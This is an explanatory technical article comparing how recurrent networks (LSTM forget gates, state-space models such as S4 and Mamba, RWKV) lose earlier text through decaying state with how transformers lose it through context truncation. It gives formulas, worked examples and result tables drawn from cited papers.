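# Forgetting in sequence models: forget gates, state-space models and RWKV compared with truncated transformer context

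## How sequence models keep and lose earlier text

A language model is a computer program that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Good predictions depend on information from earlier in the text, such as a character's name from the first chapter or a condition in the opening clause of a contract. In the study of these models, forgetting means losing such information while the model is still working through the same text. It happens in two main ways. Recurrent models fold everything they read into a memory of fixed size, where older material fades as newer material comes in. Transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, keep a separate record of each piece of text until that record is deleted.

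Forgetting within an input is the loss of information from a memory that starts empty with each new text. It differs from forgetting trained knowledge, which is the loss of facts or skills stored in the model's weights, the numbers that define the model. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, call the first kind of memory contextual memory and exclude from it both the weights and any outside database that a model may search.

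### Tokens, states and gates

A model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words; Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equates 100,000 tokens with around 75,000 words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component mixes in information from earlier tokens. Recurrent models and transformers differ in that component.

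A recurrent model reads the tokens in order and carries a state, a memory of fixed size, from each step to the next. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, write the general form as

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(s_t, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after the model has read it, and $y_t$ is the output. The functions $F$ and $G$ come from training. The size of $s_t$ stays the same however large $t$ becomes, and that condition is what makes the model recurrent in the sense used here. It covers older networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) and newer ones such as Mamba and RWKV.

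Park and Yang explain the consequence with a driver who passes dozens of cars on the way to work. If a colleague asks on arrival how many were red, the driver almost certainly can't answer, but could easily have counted them if asked before the drive. A recurrent model has the same problem whenever the question comes after the text, because it can answer only from what went into its state.

A gate is a small part of the network that computes a number, usually between 0 and 1, and multiplies something by it. When a gate multiplies the old state, as the LSTM's forget gate does, a value of 1 keeps the state whole and a value of 0 clears it. Training sets the gate's parameters, but the number depends on the incoming token, so a trained gate can in principle keep the state through filler and clear it at a change of subject. Mamba, a state-space model, has a selection gate, written Δ, that works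 the opposite way. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) describes a high Δ as nearly resetting the state in favour of the new token, and a low Δ as preserving the state and discounting the token.

Gates also differ in their inputs. An LSTM computes its gates from the previous state and the new token, whereas in RWKV, Mamba and similar newer designs, a layer computes its gates only from that layer's input. Park and Yang point out that gates in these newer models therefore have no direct access to what their own layer has stored, so retention can depend on stored content only if a lower layer passes that content up.

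### Attention, the KV cache and the context window

A transformer replaces the state with a lookup. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, a value and a query, all of them vectors. The key works as a label, the value is the content filed under the label, and the query is the search term. To produce the output at step $t$, the layer compares the current query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

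$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights $p_{t,i}$ are positive and add up to 1, and a token whose key closely matches the query receives most of the weight. Since the layer needs all the old keys and values at every step, the model stores them in the KV cache. An ordinary cache only grows, and the first token's key and value are exactly the same after a hundred thousand more tokens. The layer selects among tokens when the query arrives.

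A transformer's context window is the stretch of tokens it can attend to. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model learned from, and gives sizes of up to one million tokens for current Claude models. If a text exceeds the window, the user or the software must truncate or summarise it, according to IBM's *What is a context window?*. Truncation drops tokens, and the model then has no access to them. The simplest rule drops the oldest tokens first, and Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage conversations in this "first in, first out" way. Other rules use a score to choose which entries to drop from the KV cache.

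### How much of an old token is left

Most recurrent models of current interest update their state by a rule of one shape:

$$s_t = a_t\, s_{t-1} + w_t$$

The model multiplies the old state by the retention factor $a_t$, usually between 0 and 1, and writes $w_t$ to the state for token $t$. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gives a single recurrence that covers Mamba-2, DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and several relatives. It contains the formula above plus an optional term, the delta rule, which removes the old value stored under a key before the new one is written. In these models the state is a matrix, and $w_t$ is the outer product of a value vector and a key vector. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for NVIDIA's chips, therefore describes the state as a KV cache compressed into one matrix. Each write stores a value along the direction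 of its key, and multiplying the state by a query reads the value back out.

Applying the rule three times from an empty state shows what becomes of the first token:

$$s_1 = w_1, \qquad s_2 = a_2 w_1 + w_2, \qquad s_3 = a_3 a_2 w_1 + a_3 w_2 + w_3$$

If $a_2$ is 0.9 and $a_3$ is 0.5, then 45 per cent of the first token's trace remains in $s_3$, and 50 per cent of the second's. In general the state is a weighted sum of everything the model has written, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, express it for Mamba-2, and the weight on token $i$ at step $t$ is the product of all the retention factors since:

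$$R(i,t) = a_{i+1} \times a_{i+2} \times \cdots \times a_t$$

This product is the retained fraction. It excludes the factor for token $i$, because that factor multiplied the state before token $i$ was added.

If a model's state multiplies its trace of earlier text by the same factor $a$ at every step, the fraction left after $n$ steps is $a^n$, and the trace halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln a$ steps. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) uses the same half-life formula to describe how rounding errors fade. Even with a factor of 0.999, the trace halves in about 693 steps, and about 0.0003 of it is left after 8,192 steps, or some 6,000 words of English. To keep 99.7 per cent of the trace over those 8,192 steps, the state can lose no more than about 3.7 parts in 10 million at each step.

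| Retention factor per token | Tokens until half the trace is gone | Fraction left after 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.44 |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 0.92 |
| 0.99999963 | about 1.9 million | 0.997 |

A factor $a$ can also be converted into a length, $\tau = -1/\ln a$, the number of steps after which about 37 per cent remains. A factor of 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) treats $\tau$ as the effective context length of a recurrent model. On either measure, the difference between remembering a few paragraphs and remembering a whole book lies in the fourth, fifth or sixth decimal place of a gate's output. Real gates also vary from token to token. Because the factors multiply, one unusually low value has as much effect as thousands of ordinary ones, so a single factor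 of 0.01 cuts what remains of all earlier text to a hundredth.

In the same notation, truncating to the most recent $W$ tokens gives token $i$ a weight of 1 while $t - i$ is less than $W$, and 0 from then on. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a token 4,095 steps back keeps its full weight and the token before it has none. With a constant decay factor of 0.999 per step, both would keep about 1.7 per cent of their weight, and a token 500 steps back would keep about 61 per cent.

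*Raven* (Afzal, Bick and colleagues, 2026) describes sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, as a recurrence over a row of memory slots. Each new token overwrites one slot and leaves the others unchanged, so with four slots the fifth token replaces the first. A slot's retention factor is 0 at the step when it is overwritten and 1 at every other step. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a transformer with no truncation counts as a recurrent model if the definition allows the state to grow without limit. Capping the KV cache bounds that state.

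A weight of 1 in this comparison means only that the token's record is kept in full. How much the token contributes to an output depends on the attention weights, which the layer computes anew for each query. Tan and colleagues caution that a longer window does not by itself ensure that a model uses distant text reliably.

### How fading and truncation differ

Recurrent models usually lose earlier text gradually, whereas truncating a transformer's context removes it abruptly. However, a retention factor near 0 empties a recurrent model's state just as abruptly.

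The simplest form of truncation drops the oldest token, whatever its content. A forget gate takes content into account, but only in a limited way. Its factor $a_t$ depends on the incoming token and multiplies every older trace alike, so within one component of the state, an old token can never have a larger retained fraction than a newer one. The model can still favor an important token by writing it more strongly in the first place, or by keeping several components that fade at different rates. Kimi Delta Attention does the latter by computing a separate factor for each channel of the key, as Park, Cui and colleagues describe. Some recurrent models, however, use factors that stay fixed after training, so forgetting depends only on a token's age, and some methods for trimming a KV cache score the tokens and keep the highest-scoring ones.

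Tan and colleagues distinguish history coverage (how much of the past can influence the memory) from addressability (whether a particular past item can still be picked out). A recurrent state may cover the whole text without keeping any token as a separate item, while a truncated cache keeps each of its tokens separately addressable but covers nothing outside the window. *EdgeRock* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for details that later reasoning needs. A sliding window loses them entirely once they scroll out, while a recurrent state blurs them together.

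The blurring has a simple algebraic source. If the model wrote each value $v_j$ under its key $k_j$, then reading the state with the key of token $i$ gives

$$s_t k_i = R(i,t)\,(k_i \cdot k_i)\, v_i \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} R(j,t)\,(k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The first part is the requested value, scaled by its retained fraction. The second is interference, the contribution of every other token whose key overlaps with this one. Interference vanishes only when all the keys are at right angles to each other, which is possible for at most 128 keys if each key has 128 numbers. If two tokens have the same key, the read returns the sum of their values, and neither value can be recovered. So a large retained fraction does not guarantee that the model can read a token back. Fading weakens old tokens but also reduces their interference with recent ones, which is why Chen and colleagues treat forgetting as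 necessary for a recurrent model to work on long texts.

The remaining difference is memory use. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, allows a direct comparison because it is a hybrid model, which mixes recurrent layers with full-attention layers. By Shin's count, its 8 attention layers together add 16,384 numbers to the KV cache for every token, while its 24 recurrent layers hold a state of about 12.6 million numbers at any length. The two memories are the same size at 768 tokens, roughly a page and a half of print. Per layer, they are the same size at only 256 tokens, and beyond that a recurrent layer uses less memory than an attention layer.

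For the same layout, with two bytes to each number, Ji and colleagues put the cache at 32 KiB (kibibytes, about 33,000 bytes) per token, or 8 GiB for 262,144 tokens. The recurrent matrices take 24 MiB, about a 340th of that, and do not grow with the text. An attention layer compares each new token with all the stored ones, so its total computing work grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token. *Key-Value Means* (2026) proposes an intermediate design, a compressed memory that can either stay fixed or grow with the square root of the text's length. In the second case, a text a hundred times as long needs ten times the memory.

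## The forget gate in the LSTM

The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. It kept every stored value without decay because its designers were trying to solve a problem in training. In 2000, one of them and two colleagues added the gate because a network that never discards anything breaks down on an endless input stream.

### The vanishing learning signal

To train a network, a program works out how a small change in each weight would change the prediction error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. In a recurrent network this calculation runs backwards through the sequence. If a prediction at step 100 depends on a token at step 10, the learning signal has to pass back through 90 updates of the state, and each update multiplies it by some factor. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, write the whole journey from step $t$ back to step $t'$ as a product,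 where $h$ is the state:

$$\frac{d h_t}{d h_{t'}} = \prod_{k=t'+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

Factors below 1 shrink the learning signal exponentially, and factors above 1 can make it blow up. The product of these factors also measures how much a small change in the old state would alter the present one. So where the learning signal vanishes, the early token's influence on the state has nearly vanished too.

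The design of early networks made this problem almost unavoidable. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) review an analysis from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis. When a single unit is connected to itself, each step multiplies the signal by the connection's weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. The logistic function, then the usual choice, has a slope of at most 0.25, so any weight below 4 shrinks the signal. With a weight of 2, less than a millionth of it survives 20 steps. Larger weights generally do not help, because they push the unit onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it amplifies the signals from recent and distant tokens alike.

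The practical limit was very short. In one of their tests, the network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence, which was the same as the first. Real-time recurrent learning, a standard training method of the time, succeeded in 78 per cent of trials at its best setting when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. Exploding signals are easier to deal with. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) cap the size of the gradient, though this cannot restore a signal that has already vanished.

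### A cell that never forgets

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a unit would have to look like for the factor to be exactly 1. The answer is a linear unit with a self-connection of fixed weight 1, which holds its value until something adds to it. They built the LSTM's memory cell around this unit:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell's value, $g_t$ is the candidate value computed at step $t$, and $i_t$ is the input gate. The retention factor from the previous section is 1 at every step, so the retained fraction of every token stays at 1.

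The input gate resolves a conflict in training this kind of unit. Without it, the same incoming weight would have to store some inputs and ignore all the others, so training would pull the weight in opposite directions. An output gate resolves the similar conflict in reading the cell by shielding the rest of the network from the cell's contents when they are irrelevant.

On the repeated-symbol test with a gap of 100 steps, the LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 training sequences on average. A harder version put at least 1,000 random distractor symbols between the symbol to remember and its recall. The LSTM learned this too, after 49,000 sequences when the distractors were drawn from 1,000 different symbols, and after 203,000 when they were drawn from only 50 and each appeared far more often. Both tasks require the network to remember only one of two symbols, so they test how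 long the cell can retain information but show very little about how much it can store.

The 1997 experiments also reset the network to zero after each sequence, so the experimenter chose when it forgot everything. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew that a cell's value could drift further and further from zero if its inputs were mostly positive or mostly negative. Their remedy was to start the input gate nearly closed. Drift was then manageable within a sequence of known length. Even when they deliberately caused drift in a task that involved adding two marked numbers from a sequence of up to 1,100 entries, the network got at most 3 of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

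### Unending streams

In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) studied the LSTM without the resets on continual input, a stream not divided into sequences with marked ends. They found that the cell's value may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down.

This happens because the 1997 design passes the cell's value through a squashing function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, before the rest of the network reads it. Adding 1 to a cell at 0 moves the squashed value from 0 to 0.46, but adding 1 to a cell at 10 moves it by only about 0.00006. Because the cell discards nothing, old text can push its value so far from 0 that new text barely changes what the rest of the network receives. The function's slope is also nearly zero there, so almost no learning signal passes back through it.

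Their remedy was the forget gate, which lets the cell learn to reset itself at suitable moments. They tested it on continual versions of standard benchmarks. The best known of these benchmarks is the embedded Reber grammar, which generates strings of letters. Each string consists of B, then either T or P, then letters from an inner grammar, then the same T or P again, and finally E. Local rules make most letters partly predictable, but a network must remember the second letter to predict the second-to-last. The 1997 LSTM had failed in only 2 of 150 trials on separate strings. Gers and colleagues report that the standard LSTM and every other algorithm they tried failed on the continual versions, while the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

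A small modern rerun, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, trains two 12-cell networks, one with the forget gate and one without, on the same endless stream of Reber strings. It tests each on 60 new strings and repeats the comparison from five random starting points.

| Measure | With forget gate | Without forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct second-to-last letter, mean of five runs | 99.7% | 55% (guessing gives 50%) |
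| Range over the five runs | 98.3–100% | 45–68% |
| Letters allowed by the grammar, first run | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Size of the cell state late in the stream, first run | 28.5 | 294.8 |

The network without the forget gate had no difficulty with the local rules but failed on the one letter that needs memory, over a gap of only 6 to 17 steps. Its state was ten times as large as that of the network with the gate. In the successful network, the forget gates of several cells fall close to 0 around the E that ends a string, while the average over all cells stays near 0.7. So only some cells clear their state at the boundary, while the others keep theirs. Compared with the original, the rerun uses a different optimiser and a few more cells, among other changes, and it covers only one benchmark. cybertronai notes that the 2000 paper's other benchmark, a continual version of a noisy task from 1997,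 makes the network without the gate fail sooner.

### The update in full

With the forget gate in place, the LSTM has the form that most later work uses. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, give it as follows, with $x_t$ for the current token's vector and $h_{t-1}$ for the layer's output at the previous step:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
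$$o_t = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_{gx}x_t + W_{gh}h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices $W$ and biases $b$ are learned in training, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each cell has its own three gates. The fifth line is the general rule $s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + w_t$, with the forget gate as the retention factor $a_t$ and $i_t \odot g_t$ as the new material $w_t$.

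All three gates depend on the previous output as well as the current token, so the same word can clear a cell in one context and leave it alone in another. The gates receive the cell's value only through $h_{t-1}$, which is the cell after squashing and after the output gate. When a cell's output gate is closed, its value therefore doesn't reach the forget gate, which determines whether that value is kept. A later variant adds "peephole" connections, which feed the cell's value directly to the gates.

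### One gate for remembering and for learning to remember

If the gates are held fixed, the derivative of the cell at one step with respect to the cell at the step before is just $f_t$. Over many steps the factors multiply:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_i} = f_{i+1} \odot f_{i+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_t$$

This is the retained fraction $R(i,t)$ from the previous section, so a token's trace and the learning signal that reaches it shrink by the same factor. After 50 steps, both fall to 0.5 per cent with a gate of 0.9 and to 61 per cent with a gate of 0.99.

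A gate that starts low therefore tends to stay low. If the values in a network's cells fade within five steps, almost none of the error signal from step 100 reaches step 10, so training provides almost no evidence that the gate should have been higher. It is also unclear whether the result in the Reber experiment came from the gate scaling the stored value or from it scaling the learning signal. cybertronai lists as an open question what would happen if the gate did only one of these.

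The full learning signal also has other routes, because an earlier output affects later gates and candidates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut these routes in training and saw no significant difference in the few runs where they kept them. Kanuparthi and colleagues found that the routes can do harm when the weights are large, because the signal along them then swamps the signal through the cell, which carries the information about distant tokens. The 1997 experiments started from very small weights, which may explain the disagreement.

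Their fix blocks the side routes at random during training. On a task of repeating a string of symbols after 300 steps, the ordinary LSTM reached at best about 82 per cent accuracy, and many runs did much worse, while the modified training reached 100 per cent. Networks trained with a delay of 100 steps were then tested on longer delays. At 1,000 steps the ordinary LSTM was 29 per cent accurate and the better modified version 63 per cent. At 5,000 steps they were 15 and 42 per cent accurate. The cleaner learning signal slowed the decline in accuracy, but neither network had learned to hold the symbols indefinitely.

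### Why a change of speed calls for a gate

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive the forget gate from the requirement that if the same data arrive at a different speed, some model of the same type should handle them equally well. They call the change of speed a time warping. It can be uniform, as when every character appears ten times in a row, or irregular, as when blanks of varying length separate the characters.

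They begin with the plain recurrent network, $h_{t+1} = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_t + b)$, and treat it as a step-by-step approximation to an equation in continuous time:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(Wx(t) + Uh(t) + b) - h(t)$$

Now let the data run on another clock, so that at time $t$ the network receives $x(c(t))$ rather than $x(t)$, where $c$ is some increasing function. For the state to follow the same path on the new clock, the chain rule requires

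$$\frac{dh}{dt} = c'(t)\,\tanh(Wx(c(t)) + Uh(t) + b) - c'(t)\,h(t)$$

where $c'(t)$ is the speed of the data at time $t$. Converting back to steps of length 1 gives

$$h_{t+1} = c'_t\,\tanh(Wx_t + Uh_t + b) + (1 - c'_t)\,h_t$$

with $x_t$ now standing for the warped input. The plain network has no such factor, so it cannot represent its own slowed-down copies. Nobody tells the network the speed in advance, so it must estimate $c'_t$ from what it reads, and a learned quantity $g_t$ between 0 and 1 takes its place. The multiplier on the old state, $1 - g_t$, is a forget gate.

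If every character appears ten times in a row, the speed $g_t$ is 0.1 and the forget gate is 0.9. If the input stalls, the speed is 0, the gate is 1 and the state stays unchanged until the input resumes. The state holds information for about $1/g_t$ steps.

The result has limits, most of which Tallec and Ollivier state themselves. The invariance is only as good as the network's estimate of the speed, and it covers slowing down but not speeding up beyond one event per step. The result also concerns what a type of model can represent. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) concludes optimistically that a type of model that handles short gaps well and does not depend on speed can also learn long gaps, since a long gap is a short one stretched out. Whether training finds the right gate is a separate question, as is whether the long-range dependencies of real text look like stretched short ones.

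The prediction holds on artificial data. Tallec and Ollivier trained networks of 64 units to recall the previous character of a random sequence, which is trivial unless each character is repeated many times. Plain networks failed once the repetition became moderate. Networks with one constant, learned retention factor per unit solved the task perfectly when every character was repeated the same number of times, but not when the number varied. Gated networks solved both versions. When networks trained on up to 50 repeats were tested on up to 500, accuracy fell from 100 to around 75 per cent. The gated networks were better overall but lost accuracy faster at that range than the plain ones.

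### Tied and separate gates

The derivation yields a network in which one number sets both the share of the old state to erase and the share of new material to write. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, works this way, with $f_t = 1 - i_t$. Its state is always a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it can never grow beyond that range. However, a GRU unit cannot write a new token at full strength without erasing what it held.

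An LSTM cell can keep its old state and add new input at the same time, so the growth that Gers and colleagues diagnosed can still occur with a forget gate. If the forget gate $f$, input gate $i$ and candidate $g$ stay constant, the cell state settles at $i\,g/(1-f)$. With $f = 0.999$ and $i = g = 1$, that is 1,000, where the squashing function is nearly flat. RWKV-7, a much newer recurrent model, is vulnerable to the same kind of runaway growth.

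### From bias to memory length

Tallec and Ollivier turn their argument into a rule for setting the gates before training begins. If the inputs and outputs average out to about zero, the weighted terms inside the sigmoid roughly cancel over time, and the forget gate hovers around $\sigma(b_f)$. A memory of $T$ steps calls for a gate of $1 - 1/T$. Since the sigmoid satisfies $f/(1-f) = e^{b_f}$, the bias has to be

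$$b_f = \ln\frac{1 - 1/T}{1/T} = \ln(T-1)$$

The memory length for a given bias is therefore $1 + e^{b_f}$ steps.

| Bias $b_f$ | Forget gate | Memory in steps | Fraction left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 0.99 |

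Each increase of 2.3 in the forget gate's bias makes the memory ten times as long. To keep 99.7 per cent of a trace over 8,192 tokens, the case worked out in the previous section, the sigmoid's input would have to be about 14.8.

Common practice had been to start the forget bias at 1 or 2, and the table shows why this works only for short gaps. At a bias of 1, a cell still holds 15 per cent of a trace after 6 steps, 0.5 per cent after 17 and practically nothing after 100. The Reber rerun, which started its forget gates at this bias, had gaps of 6 to 17 steps.

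For data whose longest dependencies span $T_{\max}$ steps, the rule sets each cell's forget-gate bias $b_f$ to the logarithm of a number drawn separately and uniformly between 1 and $T_{\max} - 1$, and its input-gate bias to $b_i = -b_f$. The two gates then start out tied, with the input gate at $1/T$ for a cell whose memory lasts $T$ steps, which keeps the cell's value from growing too large. With $T_{\max} = 1{,}000$, about half the cells begin with a memory longer than 500 steps and about a tenth with one shorter than 100. Tallec and Ollivier recommend these only as starting values, because a rare event may require an abrupt change in how fast the cell forgets. In their tests, the rule greatly improved results on artificial tasks with long delays but improved them only slightly or not at all on text.

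*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) extends the same idea to networks that have already learned one time scale. It considers a simple time-lag system, in which a quantity drifts towards its input at a fixed rate, and proves that a network built for one speed can reproduce the system at another speed if the biases of its forget and input gates are shifted.

Long memory remains sensitive to small changes in the gate even when the gate starts at the right value. Zucchet and Orvieto studied a unit with a constant retention factor $\lambda$ and found that its state becomes ever more sensitive to $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1, although no signal explodes in the usual sense. This happens because $\lambda$ acts at every step, and a longer memory accumulates the effects of more steps. By their formula, for inputs unrelated to one another, the typical sensitivity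 grows about 32-fold each time the memory becomes ten times as long. Sensitivity to the gate's bias grows only about threefold, because the sigmoid is nearly flat near 1 and a change in the bias moves the gate very little. In untrained GRUs reading real sentences, with biases set by Tallec and Ollivier's rule, Zucchet and Orvieto found that the learning signal stayed the same size whatever the memory length. Preliminary runs with LSTMs showed the same pattern.

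## Decay in state-space models, from HiPPO to Mamba-3

State-space models are recurrent models that begin from a continuous-time equation and update their state linearly. They grew out of the problem of summarising a signal of any length in a fixed set of numbers and updating that summary as the signal arrives, which is a different problem from the LSTM's. Early state-space models forgot at a rate that was fixed after training, but in Mamba (2023) the rate depends on the text.

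### A curve fitted to the past

*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats the input as a curve over time and fits a polynomial to everything seen so far. The state is the list of the polynomial's $N$ coefficients. With $N = 1$ the polynomial is a constant, so the state is an average of the past, and each further coefficient adds finer detail.

A few coefficients cannot fit the whole past equally well, so the method needs a weighting that determines which parts of the past matter most, and therefore how it forgets. A sliding window gives equal weight to the most recent stretch and none to anything older. An exponential weighting fades the past at a constant rate. The paper's main proposal gives equal weight to the whole history, so at time $t$ each moment has weight $1/t$.

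For each weighting, the best coefficients obey a linear differential equation, so the model can update them without going back to the signal. With a sliding window, the update has to subtract the value leaving the window. The model no longer has that value, so it uses an estimate from its own fitted curve. A transformer that truncates its context does not have this problem, because it stores the exact record until deletion.

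The whole-history weighting is easiest to follow with $N = 1$, where the update becomes a running average:

$$s_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right) s_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t}\, f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the input at step $t$. The retention factor is $(t-1)/t$, and the product of these factors from step $i+1$ to step $t$ is $i/t$, the fraction of input $i$'s trace that remains. The input at step 100 has half its trace left at step 200 and a tenth at step 1,000. It entered with weight 1/100, so at step 1,000 its weight is 1/1,000, the same as every other input's. Traces fade more slowly as the sequence grows, because the number of steps a trace takes to halve equals the length of the sequence so far.

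This design needs no setting for memory length. Gu and colleagues tested the benefit by recognising handwritten characters from pen movements, with test data sampled twice or half as fast as the training data. An LSTM fell to 32 and 28 per cent accuracy, while the whole-history model reached 89 and 90 per cent. On another task, the sliding-window version did well only when its window had about the right length. The whole-history memory also accurately reconstructed a signal of a million steps from 256 numbers, whereas an LSTM failed at 1,000 steps. But that signal was smooth, and their error bound depends on smoothness. Text jumps from one value to the next, so the bound is much weaker for it.

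### From a decay rate to a retention factor

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned this memory into a trainable layer called S4. It starts from the equations

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = A\,s(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,s(t)$$

where $A$ governs how the state changes on its own, $B$ how the input enters it and $C$ how the layer reads it. The starting value of $A$ matters a great deal. In an earlier layer of the same kind, replacing a random $A$ with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on recognising digits pixel by pixel from 60 to 98 per cent.

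Text arrives in separate tokens, so the model has to convert the continuous equation into steps, a procedure known as discretisation. Take one component of the state, with $A$ a negative number. With no input, the equation has the solution $s(t) = e^{tA}s(0)$. If each token takes up a stretch of time $\Delta$, the state shrinks by the factor

$$a = e^{\Delta A}$$

at every token. This is the retention factor. With $A = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, it is about 0.999. After $n$ tokens the fraction left is $e^{n\Delta A}$, so the trace falls to 37 per cent after $1/(\Delta|A|)$ tokens, or 1,000 in this case.

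When $A$ is a matrix, its eigenvalues (the growth or decay rates of its independent components) replace the single number, and each component has its own factor in the stepwise update. A component grows without limit if its factor has a size above 1, fades if the size is below 1, and would last forever if the size is exactly 1, a boundary that control engineers call marginal stability. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), a review from control theory, links long-range memory to eigenvalues close to this boundary. The HiPPO matrix has eigenvalues $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, so a model built on it has one component that decays slowly and many that decay faster. Under the exponential rule, a negative rate can never give a factor above 1.

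S4 itself used a different rule, the bilinear method, which approximates the exponential by $(1 + \Delta A/2)/(1 - \Delta A/2)$. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, list the rules that various models use, and the later variants S4D and S5 have the exponential. Working out both for $A = -1$ shows where they part:

| Step size Δ | Exponential rule | Bilinear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
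| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.67 |

S4 initialized $\Delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, where it makes no difference whether the decay factor is exponential or bilinear. The choice matters a lot for a model that has to clear its state on demand, because as $\Delta$ grows, the exponential factor goes to 0 but the bilinear factor goes to −1, which would keep the old state and flip its sign.

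S4 also changed how the memory forgets. It took the matrix for the whole-history weighting but dropped the factor $1/t$, so that every step used the same numbers. That made the layer equivalent to a convolution, a fixed set of weights by distance, which a computer can apply to all positions at once in training. At first nobody had a mathematical account of why the matrix still worked. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, supplied one. They multiply $A$ and $B$ by the speed $a'(t)$ of any smooth clock $a(t)$, and prove that the resulting state gives the moment $s$ a weight of

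$$a'(s)\, e^{-(a(t) - a(s))}$$

The second factor depends only on how far the clock has moved since the input arrived. A clock that slows down as $1/t$ gives the whole-history average. A clock that runs at constant speed, as in S4, gives a weight of $e^{-(t-s)}$, so S4 forgets exponentially and a token $n$ steps back has weight $e^{-n\Delta}$. The step size $\Delta$ therefore sets how far back the layer can use its input, and its starting range of 0.001 to 0.1 corresponds to memories of 1,000 down to 10 tokens.

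### Mamba's selection gate

An S4 layer decays its state by the same factors whatever the input. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) demonstrates this limitation with selective copying, a task in which a model must memorise a few symbols scattered at random among filler and then repeat them. A network of S4 layers reached 18 per cent accuracy. Letting the layers' parameters depend on the token, with no other change, raised accuracy to 97 per cent. The full Mamba model reached 99.8 per cent.

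A Mamba layer splits each token's vector into channels and keeps $N$ state numbers for every channel. It then processes the token as follows:

1. It computes the selection gate $\Delta_t$, one number per channel. A linear function of the token's vector, plus a learned bias, gives a number $z$, and the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^z)$ turns $z$ into a positive step size.
2. It computes $B_t$ and $C_t$, also by linear functions of the token's vector. The matrix $A$, which holds the decay rates, is a learned constant and the same for all tokens.
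3. It fades the old state and adds the token:

$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t$$

4. It reads the output as $y_t = C_t \cdot s_t$.

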